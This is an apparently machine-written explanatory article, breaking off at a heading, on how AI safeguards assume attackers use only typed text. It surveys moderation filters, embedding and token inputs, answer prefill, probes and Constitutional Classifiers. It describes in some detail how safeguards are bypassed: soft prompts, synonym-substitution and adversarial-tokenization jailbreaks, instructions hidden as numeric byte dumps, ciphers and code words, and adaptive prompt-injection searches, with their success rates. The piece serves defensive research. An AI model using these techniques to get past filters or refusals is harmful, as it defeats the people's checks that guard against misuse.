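# AI safeguards that assume the attacker can use only one kind of input

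## How an input reaches a model, and what safeguards assume about it

An AI safeguard keeps a model from producing output its developer does not want, such as instructions for making a weapon. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. A moderation layer is a separate filter or classifier that inspects the model's inputs or outputs. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer reveals or uses chosen knowledge. Concept erasure does something similar to an image generator, which should then stop producing a chosen subject or style.

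Developers mostly build and test safeguards against an attacker who types, as most chatbot users do. The interface assumption is the premise, often unstated, that every input an attacker can send passes through a particular channel, such as typed text. But typed text is only the first of several forms a request takes on its way through the system, and an attacker who can enter at a later point may bypass the safeguard entirely.

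### One request, step by step

When someone types a question into a hosted chatbot, one that runs on the provider's servers, the question may go first to a moderation layer. OpenAI offers one to outside developers for free. Its documentation, *Moderation*, lists thirteen categories of harm, and the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each. The application's developer decides what to do about a high score, because the classifier doesn't block anything itself.

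Next the server puts the question into a chat template. The user sees a series of messages from two speakers, but the model gets one long sequence, according to *Chat templates*, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The template joins the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier messages and the new question, with special markers to show where each speaker begins and ends. For many models it finishes with a marker that opens the model's turn. The model then replies by continuing the sequence.

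A tokenizer splits this sequence into tokens, which are pieces of text from the language model's fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. Many texts can be split in more than one way, but the standard tokenizer always produces the same split for a given text, called the canonical tokenization.

Each token number identifies a row in the embedding table. The row is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a token or other input inside the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta (anyone can download, run and change its parameters), the table has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers each. After the look-up, the model works on embeddings rather than text. The embeddings pass through 32 transformer layers, each of which moves information between positions and revises the numbers at every position. The model then assigns a probability to every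 token in the vocabulary, and the server picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

The server stores the intermediate results for the context the model has already read, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This store is called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it holds. In Llama 3.1 8B, it holds 65,536 numbers per token, sixteen times as many as the token's initial embedding.

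Finally, the reply may pass through a second filter. If an application shows the reply word by word, the user reads it before OpenAI's scores arrive, because those come only once the reply is complete. Anthropic's more elaborate system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges the question and answer together. It relies partly on linear probes, very simple classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input instead of its words. A probe combined with a small separate classifier could outperform the small classifier alone with a hundredth of the computation, when both systems were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

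### Where else an input can enter

Images bypass the tokenizer. A separate network, called an encoder, turns them into embeddings, and the server inserts these among the embeddings of the surrounding text. Sound can be processed the same way. A filter that accepts only text therefore misses both, and a filter that accepts images may check them for fewer kinds of harm. In OpenAI's classifier, seven of the thirteen categories, including advice on committing illicit acts, apply only to text. An image sent without text scores 0 in all seven, whatever it shows. The classifier does not accept audio.

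A client can also skip the embedding table, since the look-up happens before the model runs. The documentation for vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, points out in *Prompt Embedding Inputs* that a model can process embeddings that belong to no token in its vocabulary. An attacker can search for such embeddings by optimization, and the result is called a soft prompt. The server's operator can turn on an option that lets clients send embeddings instead of text. The documentation reserves this option for trusted users, but it warns only that badly shaped data may crash the program and does not mention harmful requests. One of the two endpoints that accept embeddings also requires the client to supply the system prompt and speaker markers as embeddings, so the operator writes no part of the sequence.

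The feature has legitimate uses. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* gives the example of another system, such as an image encoder, that has already produced embeddings and needs to pass them on. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* presents the feature as a way to protect confidential data, because the client converts a sensitive prompt before sending it and the server never receives the original wording. The server may then record the prompt's length as zero tokens. Withholding the text also hinders moderation, because a text filter on that server would have nothing to check. vLLM also accepts ready-made embeddings for images, audio and video, with a default limit of 2 GiB of memory per payload.

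The answer prefix, at the other end of the sequence, is text placed at the start of the model's reply before it begins to generate. The model then continues from that text. Hugging Face recommends this for getting replies in a fixed data format, and Anthropic did too for a time, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. Anthropic has since restricted the practice. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request with an answer prefix can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model it launched in October 2026.

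Someone who can write to the KV cache can replace the record of what the model has read without sending any input. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and direct edits to the weights change the model itself, so they are not part of the input path. Changing a model's weights or internal activations, rather than its input, is called tampering.

### The assumption stated exactly

Let $M$ be the model, taken as a function from sequences of embeddings to replies (ignore the randomness), and let $D$ be the set of all inputs that $M$ can compute on. Let $T$ be the set of texts that a user can type, and let $g$ be the path from the keyboard to the first layer: template, tokenizer, look-up. The interface can then produce the inputs in $g(T)$, which is a small part of $D$. A safeguard comes with a claim of this form:

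$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad M(x) \text{ is safe.}$$

The interface assumption takes $X$ to be $g(T)$. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that some attacker can deliver. The claim protects against that attacker only if $A$ lies inside $X$. If it does not, the claim may still be true, but it doesn't cover the inputs in $A$ that fall outside $X$. An ordinary jailbreak, in which a typed prompt gets a harmful reply, makes the claim false because the prompt is inside $X$. If an image or a set of embeddings outside $X$ gets the same reply, the claim can still be true, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can deliver such inputs.

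A moderation layer is not part of $M$, so a provider that uses one is making a claim about the filter and the model together. Someone who reaches the model by another route interacts with $M$ alone. Access to the weights is a more serious problem because it lets the attacker replace $M$ with a different model $M'$. The provider's claim does not apply to $M'$, so even a proof that covered all of $D$ would not help.

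$g(T)$ is much smaller than $D$. For Llama 3.1 8B, there are $128{,}256^{20}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, or about $10^{102}$, which is too many to test more than a vanishing fraction. Typed text can produce only some of these, because it always arrives in its canonical tokenization. The embeddings for 20 positions form a space of $20 \times 4{,}096 = 81{,}920$ dimensions, in which the prompts are isolated points with a total volume of zero. Computers round numbers, so the space is not quite continuous, but at 16 bits per number it still holds roughly $10^{394{,}000}$ distinct inputs.

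This count does not show that the model misbehaves in the gaps. The model's probabilities vary continuously with the embeddings, so if the model refuses a prompt, it will refuse an extremely close input with nearly the same probability. But refusal training on text does not determine how close the input must be, and most of the space is not close to any prompt, so the model's behavior there has to be found by experiment. The gaps also make the search easier for an attacker who has the weights, because calculus gives a direction in which to adjust every number at once, whereas tokens can only be swapped whole.

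### Checks that an attacker cannot go around

Computer security researchers faced this problem half a century ago, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A panel of experts studied how to do this safely. They were worried about an attacker who had a legitimate account and could write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the panel's solution, a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

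Anderson gave the Honeywell 635 as an example of a real machine that fell short. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that check suspended, even when it was acting for a user. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely.

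By 1975 security engineers called the general form of the second requirement complete mediation. Under this principle, the system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Engineers should also be suspicious of any design that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the facts behind it may have changed.

AI safeguards do poorly by these standards, in different ways. A moderation layer on a provider's server is a separate mechanism that outsiders cannot alter, but it can be skipped if any route to the model avoids it. Refusal training changes the model itself, so no input can be routed around it. But there is no separate mechanism to inspect, because the same billions of parameters do everything else as well. Neither safeguard is small enough to analyse completely, and testing does not make up for this. Anderson remarked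 that when a team of hired attackers fails to break into a system, its security is unknown. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) similarly states that tests with inputs give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do.

### Who enforces the assumption

An interface assumption can still be legitimate. Anderson himself relied on one. He thought a secure query system was feasible on the computers of 1972 if its checks covered the whole database and users could use only the query facilities and not program the machine, a restriction the machine's owner could enforce.

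Likewise, if a hosted chatbot's servers accept only text, attackers can send only text, and the provider can base a safeguard on that fact. Problems arise when the provider assumes something without checking it. For example, Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to programmers in encrypted blocks, which they send back with each new turn of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how a user could edit the earlier conversation and so get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning, which is valuable to anyone training a rival model. The system now compares each returned block with the conversation that produced it and by default rejects a mismatch. Anthropic applies this check to every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which were released on November 9, 2026. The check is meant to stop copying rather than harmful answers, but it is complete mediation in the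 old sense because the server checks that each block belongs where the user puts it.

Downloaded weights cannot force a tokenizer to run before the model or a filter to run after it. A developer may ship a chat template and a moderation model with the weights, but the attacker runs the software and decides whether to use them and whether to accept embeddings as input. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) says researchers tended to study only token-level attacks because applications such as ChatGPT were mostly reachable through interfaces that accepted only natural language. Someone who holds the weights is not limited to natural language, and can also train the model to stop refusing requests.

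Someone can have deep access to a model without possessing its file. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a "de facto white-box" arrangement in which outside testers can indirectly run any process they like on the model without copying its parameters. The provider keeps control of the machine, so it can still enforce rules.

### Levels of access

The table sorts attackers by the point at which they can write something into the system.

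| Level | What the attacker supplies | What the attacker gets past | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A typed message | Nothing | Any user |
| Tokens | Token numbers | The tokenizer's choice of splitting | Clients of servers that accept token numbers |
| Embeddings | Lists of numbers | Tokenizer, embedding table, filters that need text | Clients of servers with the option switched on |
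| Other modalities | Images or sound | Tokenizer, filters that need text | Any user of a chatbot that takes them |
| Model state | The opening of the reply, or a stored KV cache | The normal start of the reply, or the reading of the input | Clients where the provider allows prefixes; for the cache, whoever can write to it |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples | The model's existing training, in part | Customers of a fine-tuning service |
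| Weights | A changed model | Everything | Anyone, if the model is open-weight |

Another common classification largely tracks how much of the model a person can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) applies it to outside evaluators, dividing their access into black-box (sending queries and seeing outputs), grey-box (some internals, such as embeddings and activations, plus fine-tuning on one's own data) and white-box (everything, including gradients). The classification is less helpful for identifying which safeguards a person faces, because the paper's black-box level can include permission to switch off the safety classifiers.

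*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists seven types of attacker, some of whom need no account with the provider. One plants text in a web page or an email that the model will later retrieve. Another tampers with the software supply chain, including tokenizers. As described, none of the seven supplies embeddings or a stored cache to the model.

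The rows are not ranked. An ordinary user with a phone can often send a picture but cannot control how the tokenizer splits a sentence, and a customer allowed to fine-tune a model may still have to send it text. Only the last row includes all the others. Someone with the weights can supply input at any point on the path, as often as they like, on a machine the provider cannot see.

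## Filters that read text before the model does

A moderation layer usually checks the user's message first, while it is still text. Developers like this because they can add or change a filter without retraining the model. The filter may apply written rules, measure how unusual the text is, or use a neural network trained on examples, and each method depends on different properties of the text.

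### Rules, perplexity and trained classifiers

A keyword filter searches a message for words on a list. A pattern rule matches any string of a given form, such as sixteen digits in a row. Both are fast, and an engineer can see why they blocked a message. But both compare characters, so they miss a forbidden string that is spelled in an unexpected way. Natanzi and Tang point out that attackers can keep a message's meaning while changing its script, Unicode characters, word boundaries or language. They recommend converting text to a standard form first, and adding checks on its meaning and on what the model does next.

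A perplexity filter looks for text that hardly anyone would write. Many automated jailbreaks add a suffix of apparently random tokens, which a search program has chosen because they make the model comply. A language model can detect such a suffix because it assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right).$$

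A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely options.

Suppose a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/10 each, followed by a 10-token suffix with a probability of 1/100,000 each. The suffix alone has a perplexity of 100,000. But the perplexity of the whole prompt is only $10^{1.4}$, or about 25, because the ordinary tokens dominate the average. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, therefore slide a window of $W$ tokens along the prompt and keep the highest value:

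$$\text{MaxPPL}_W = \max_t\, \exp\left(-\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=0}^{W-1}\ln P(t_{t+i} \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right).$$

The filter used a window of ten tokens and a threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts. It needs the complete text and a language model to score it, but that model can be different from the one the filter protects.

A classifier is trained on labelled examples. Llama Guard, which Meta introduced in 2023, is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is much smaller, with 86 million parameters, and looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections (text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction). It takes at most 512 tokens at a time, so an application has to split long documents into pieces. A classifier can catch a paraphrase that no rule anticipates, but the text must resemble something in its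 training data. Attackers can also exploit the way its own tokenizer splits words.

### Why fluent attacks defeat perplexity filters

Perplexity filters block unusual text, but most harmful requests are worded normally. Mura and colleagues sent 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, to thirteen open-weight models. The filter let almost all of the unaltered requests through. Qwen-7B answered 43.4% of them without the filter and 42.8% with it.

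The filter did stop attacks that rely on a suffix. GCG, which uses gradients to choose the suffix, got a harmful answer from Mistral-7B in 79.9% of attempts without the filter and in none with it. Long cover stories also did badly, even fairly readable ones, because a few odd stretches of text were enough to push one window over the threshold.

LatentBreak, the attack that Mura and colleagues designed in response, replaces words in the request with synonyms instead of adding a suffix. It keeps each replacement that moves the model's internal representation of the prompt toward the average for harmless prompts. A second language model checks that the request still means the same thing. On Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded 75.5% of the time without the filter and 71.1% with it. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 10.7% and 9.4%, so nearly all the protection there came from the model's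 own refusals. Lowering the filter's threshold would not help much, because these prompts are about as predictable as ordinary prose and the filter would block both.

To run LatentBreak, an attacker needs the target model's internal activations. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026) produced fluent prompts using only the target's replies, though their prompts were meant to waste the provider's computing power by causing extremely long answers. Earlier attacks of this type searched over lists of random numbers and converted each list to the nearest tokens, which produced gibberish. The new attack converts them with a diffusion language model, which has learned to turn random noise into natural text. In one attack framework, this reduced perplexity per character from between a thousand and ten million to between 3 and 5,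 and the search still found prompts that caused extremely long answers in nine of the ten models tested.

Anyone could type these prompts into a chat window, so they defeat the filter even when the interface assumption holds. A perplexity filter also depends on the assumption that an attack will look odd.

### Two views of one input

A more basic problem arises when the attacker can use other kinds of input, because the filter may receive less than the model does. Let $u$ be whatever the attacker submits and $v(u)$ the part or version of it that reaches the filter. If some harmless input $u'$ has $v(u') = v(u)$, the filter can't tell them apart and must give both the same verdict, however good it is. For example, $v(u)$ is empty when someone sends only a picture past a text-only filter, and it contains only the words when the filter works from a transcript of speech.

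More often, the evidence reaches the filter in a form it cannot interpret. For example, a large model may be able to decode a cipher that a small classifier cannot. A more capable filter in the same place may be enough to fix this, whereas if the evidence never reaches the filter, the developer has to check somewhere else on the path.

### A message stored as numbers

In *Hiding in Plain Floats*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) built a pipeline to test filters that inspect only text. It accepts a configuration file for something a computer will generate, such as a sound or a piece of terrain. Trusted code decodes some auxiliary numbers into bytes as it turns the file into a readable report. A commercial language model then summarizes the report or extracts its main fields. The attacker can submit a file but cannot change the code, the model's instructions or the defenses.

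The attacker wants the model's output to include a false statement, such as a failing quality grade that another program might act on. Sinha and Chavan used harmless markers phrased as ordinary metadata, without commands. They stored each statement in the file either as text or as an array of decimal numbers. The report then showed it either as a sentence or as a byte dump, a file-inspection format that breaks sentences across short lines.

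Sinha and Chavan ran 14,400 trials with an attack on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some trials had no defense, some included a warning to ignore embedded instructions, and some used a pattern rule to remove suspicious lines from the report. The strongest defense scanned both the file and the report with two classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and a simple word-statistics model that they had trained on their own false statements. The table shows leakage, the share of trials in which the false marker appeared anywhere in the model's output.

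| Stored in the file as | Shown in the report as | No defense | Warning | Pattern rule | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 92.7% | 73.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Text | Byte dump | 98.3% | 93.9% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Numbers | Text | 84.8% | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Numbers | Byte dump | 94.0% | 80.6% | 95.0% | 94.3% |

The classifiers caught the plain text every time but never caught the version that used both numbers and a byte dump. The word-statistics model never scored that version above 0.225, well below the 0.5 required to block it. Sinha and Chavan repeated the test with RoBERTa, a neural network with 125 million parameters, and it caught nothing even when they lowered the threshold to 0.05.

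Leakage counts cases where the model quotes the marker but refuses to use it, so it overstates the damage. Sinha and Chavan also report a stricter measure for the numeric version against the classifiers. The model passed on the false grade without a warning in 81.6% of trials and copied a false configuration entry into its structured output in 64.5%. It put a false tracking code near the start of its answer, where the attacker wanted it, in only 28.8%.

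Some details of the setup favored the attack. All the attack examples in the classifiers' training data used readable text, so the experiment does not show how a classifier would do after training on numeric ones. Prompt Guard 2 by itself caught none of the false statements, even in plain text, because Meta designed it to find commands. In a follow-up with 360 attacked samples, Sinha and Chavan added a simple rule that recognizes lines of a byte dump. Leakage fell from 95.6% to 0%, and the legitimate tasks still worked. The rule depends on this pipeline always printing decoded bytes in the same format. Sinha and Chavan do not claim that any production system decodes numbers in exactly this way.

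The two scans failed for different reasons. The file contained only numbers, so the first scan had no words to examine. The second scan covered the same report that the model received, but its small classifiers could not piece the sentences together from the dump as the model could. A larger classifier such as Llama Guard might have managed it, but the study did not include one. Sinha and Chavan prefer to fix the problem before decoding, with a parser that accepts only the numbers a task needs and never turns unneeded fields into text for the model. This would enforce the narrow interface that the pipeline they tested was only assumed to have.

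### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Sinha and Chavan designed their attack around the defense. Many published tests instead replay a fixed list of old attacks, which a defense may have been trained on. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defenses with methods adapted to each one. One method had a language model propose variations on a prompt and kept those that scored best. Another used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks, and a third used gradients. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

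Four of the twelve were filters. Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google has not published the design of the fourth, Model Armor. The attacker's task was prompt injection, which means planting text in, say, an email so that an AI agent reading it does something the user did not ask for. The automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts resembled routine office notices, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

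The search received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which an outsider usually wouldn't have. The contestants had only limited feedback but still produced 123 successful injections against the filters in the strictest setting. On a selected set of scenarios that both attempted, the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them and the search succeeded in 69%.

Defenses without a filter did no better. Spotlighting marks untrusted text and tells the model to treat it with caution, much like the warning in the float-array experiment. The success rate of attacks against it was as low as 1% with a fixed list of attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to interrupt its own harmful output, failed in every case.

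Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers. But a high score on known attacks is weak evidence that a filter will stop new ones. For example, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, July 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic already knew about that technique.

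### Checking the reply as well as the prompt

Anthropic paid people to try to break the filters described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The filters are trained using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model generates example prompts and replies for each topic, and the developers translate, paraphrase and disguise them to vary the training set. One classifier checks prompts, and another checks the reply as the model writes it, estimating at every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the server stops the reply.

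An output classifier does not assume that the request arrives in a particular form. The request can be text, a picture or a list of numbers, and the classifier can still judge the reply as long as the reply is legible. On a sample of prompts from the red-teaming program, a model with safety training alone gave a harmful answer 14% of the time. The input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

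In the main test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours searching a prototype for a universal jailbreak, with rewards of up to $15,000. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. No one found a strategy that got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. The researchers traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software fault: the server kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged a reply.

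A more practical version cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week. According to Anthropic's announcement, 339 people took part and one team found a universal jailbreak near the end. The most successful strategies included using ciphers and replacing the name of a dangerous chemical with that of a harmless one.

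Code words work because neither classifier sees the whole conversation. The output classifier reads about a harmless substance without seeing the prompt that gave its name another meaning. An attacker can also scatter fragments of a request through a long piece of computer code so that the input classifier doesn't flag it. Such disguises make the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with another. But the gap between those two results suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces performance less.

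The next system, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt, so it does not assume that each side of a conversation makes sense on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts an attack as high-risk if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The improvement is plausible, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four such attacks.

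The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced. Anthropic reduced the computation with a two-stage design, in which a smaller classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one. Because the first stage can only pass traffic to the second, its false alarms do not cause refusals. No participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for this system, but outside experts using automated tools did after substantial effort.

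### Checking the model's activations

The latest design replaces the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe on the protected model's activations. At token $t$, the probe computes

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot \psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ is a list of activations from all the layers, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The system averages the scores over successive tokens, so that one odd word does not end a reply. The model has to compute the activations anyway, which makes the probe almost free. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. When the probe's score is high, a separate classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores. The combination works well partly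 because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computation, relative to the first row | High-risk attacks found per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

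The last row is based on about 1,700 hours of attacks, in which testers found one high-risk attack and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers use roughly 1% as much computation as the model itself. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the table's first row.

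A probe doesn't need legible text because it uses the model's activations, which every input produces, whether it is a sentence, a picture or a soft prompt. But Anthropic trained this probe on text exchanges, so its accuracy on other kinds of input needs a separate test.

Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. LatentBreak is a partial counterexample because it makes the representation of a harmful prompt resemble those of harmless ones. However, Mura and colleagues used it against the model's refusals, not against a probe, and they needed access to activations that a hosted chatbot does not reveal. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger when the attacker is an outsider than when the attacker has the model's weights.

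The averages in the table also don't show which users are most affected by false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%. The company wanted fewer false alarms but kept its restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology.

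Anthropic has since added a check that uses the protected model itself. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each reply for Claude to assess the conversation, which is still in the KV cache. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The check helps Anthropic detect misuse but does not block the reply, because the assessment comes afterward. Because the same model produces both, a prompt that manipulates the reply might also manipulate the assessment.

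## Tokenizers and alternative splittings of the same text

The tokenizer runs after any text filter has checked the message. An attacker who can supply tokens directly can keep every letter of a harmful request and change only the boundaries between tokens.

### How a tokenizer arrives at one splitting

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with a vocabulary of single bytes, which in English text are single characters. It finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. To split a new text, the tokenizer starts from single bytes and applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

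Suppose a tokenizer has learned three merges in this order: t + h, e + r, th + e. The word "there" starts as five letters. The first merge gives [th, e, r, e] and the second gives [th, er, e]. The third doesn't apply, because the first "e" has already merged with the "r", so the canonical tokenization is [th, er, e]. The tokenizer never produces [the, r, e] for this word, although all three tokens are in its vocabulary.

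*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin". The Llama 3 tokenizer splits it into [p, enguin], but [peng, uin] spells the same word with tokens from the same vocabulary. A seven-letter word has six gaps between letters, and each may or may not be a token boundary, so the word has at most $2^6 = 64$ splittings. The true number is usually smaller because every piece must be in the vocabulary. The limit doubles with each extra character, and for a request of 60 characters it is $2^{59}$, or about $6 \times 10^{17}$.

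### Understanding carries over better than refusal

Developers train language models almost entirely on canonical tokenizations, but the models can still mostly understand text that is split differently. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks with the questions split at random. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. Splitting the text into single characters lowered performance further, but Qwen still kept 90.8%. On arithmetic with ten-digit numbers, grouping the digits from the right instead of the left raised Llama's accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.

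Models that had only been through pretraining did much worse. Given a question split into single characters, they wrote misspelled gibberish that was sometimes on topic. Zheng and colleagues think such a model treats the unusual splitting as bad spelling and continues in the same style. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer in its own style instead.

Different splittings of the same text never become fully equivalent inside the model. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) compared OLMo 2 7B's internal representations of the same prompt, split in different ways, over the course of pretraining. The average shift away from the representation of the canonical splitting shrank as training went on, except in the final layer, where it grew.

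Geh and colleagues tested whether refusals also carry over to alternative splittings. They randomly sampled splittings of one request for malware and graded the replies of three open-weight models with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that gives 0 to a refusal or a useless answer and up to 1 to a relevant, accurate one. Replies to the canonical tokenization tended to score lowest. Llama 3's scores rose as the splittings differed more from the canonical one and then fell again, perhaps because the model was interpreting the request less accurately.

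Their explanation is that pretraining uses so much text that the model learns the meaning of many splittings of a word, while refusal training is a small adjustment made only on canonically split text. This is plausible, but the amount of data probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Instruction tuning is also a small adjustment made on canonical text, yet the model still answers fluently when the text is split in other ways.

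### Searching for a splitting that works

Random sampling is a slow way to find the most effective splitting, so Geh and colleagues wrote a search. It measures how far apart two splittings are with an edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be inserted to turn the first into the second and ignores deletions. Turning [p, enguin] into [peng, uin] takes two new tokens, so the distance is 2. Splitting [p, enguin] into single letters takes six, because the "p" is already there.

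Let $\mathcal{T}(x)$ be the set of all splittings of a request $x$, and let $r$ be a compliant opening for the reply. The attacker wants

$$v^* = \arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{T}(x)} P(r \mid v),$$

the splitting that makes the model most likely to begin with $r$. Checking all of $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is hopeless. But the splittings at distance 2 from a given one are few enough to handle, and a chain of such small steps can connect any two splittings. The search scores some of these neighbors, moves to the best and repeats. To compute the scores, the attacker must be able to read the model's probabilities as well as send it tokens.

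The table gives average StrongREJECT scores on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The last two columns cover attacks that change the text, namely GCG (described earlier), AutoDAN and FFA. AutoDAN evolves text to put around the request, and FFA wraps the request in a fixed deceptive template.

| Model | Canonical | Searched splitting, same text | Best of the three text attacks | Searched splitting plus AutoDAN |
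|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 | 0.275 | 0.073 (GCG) | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.429 (AutoDAN) | 0.390 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 | 0.214 | 0.447 (FFA) | 0.670 |

The score of 0.275 is an average grade, not an attack success rate. When GPT-4o mini was the judge and only its most severe rating counted as a success, the same attack raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 1.1% to 23.7%. The attack was much weaker on Gemma 2, where the corresponding rate was 6.1%. On a second set of 100 requests, it raised Gemma 2's average score only from 0.042 to 0.104.

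On Llama 3, combining AutoDAN's text with the alternative splitting made the attack less effective than the splitting alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Meta's safety training may have covered known jailbreaks, so the familiar wording caused the model to refuse again.

### Classifiers and prompt injection

Llama Guard uses the Llama 3 tokenizer, and Google's classifier ShieldGemma uses Gemma 2's, so Geh and colleagues could test both classifiers with the splittings they had found for the chat models. The share of AdvBench requests that Llama Guard missed rose from 3.3% to 16.2%. ShieldGemma offered little protection even before the attack, missing 53.3% of the plainly worded requests, and its share rose to 63.3%.

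These results depend on the classifier receiving the attacker's tokens. Many filters receive text and split it themselves, so the attacker's splitting never reaches them. With that setup, Llama Guard would be back at 3.3%. Against such filters, the attack is weaker than a cipher or a cover story because the harmful request is in plain words.

The third test was prompt injection, in which an attacker sits between an honest user and the model and appends an instruction to produce offensive output. The user's words keep their canonical tokenization, and only the appended instruction is split differently. Across 440 combinations of request, instruction and target output, the altered splitting consistently raised the success rate. The attacker must be able to supply tokens directly. Planting text in a web page would not work, because the server would tokenize the page in the normal way.

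### Who can send tokens

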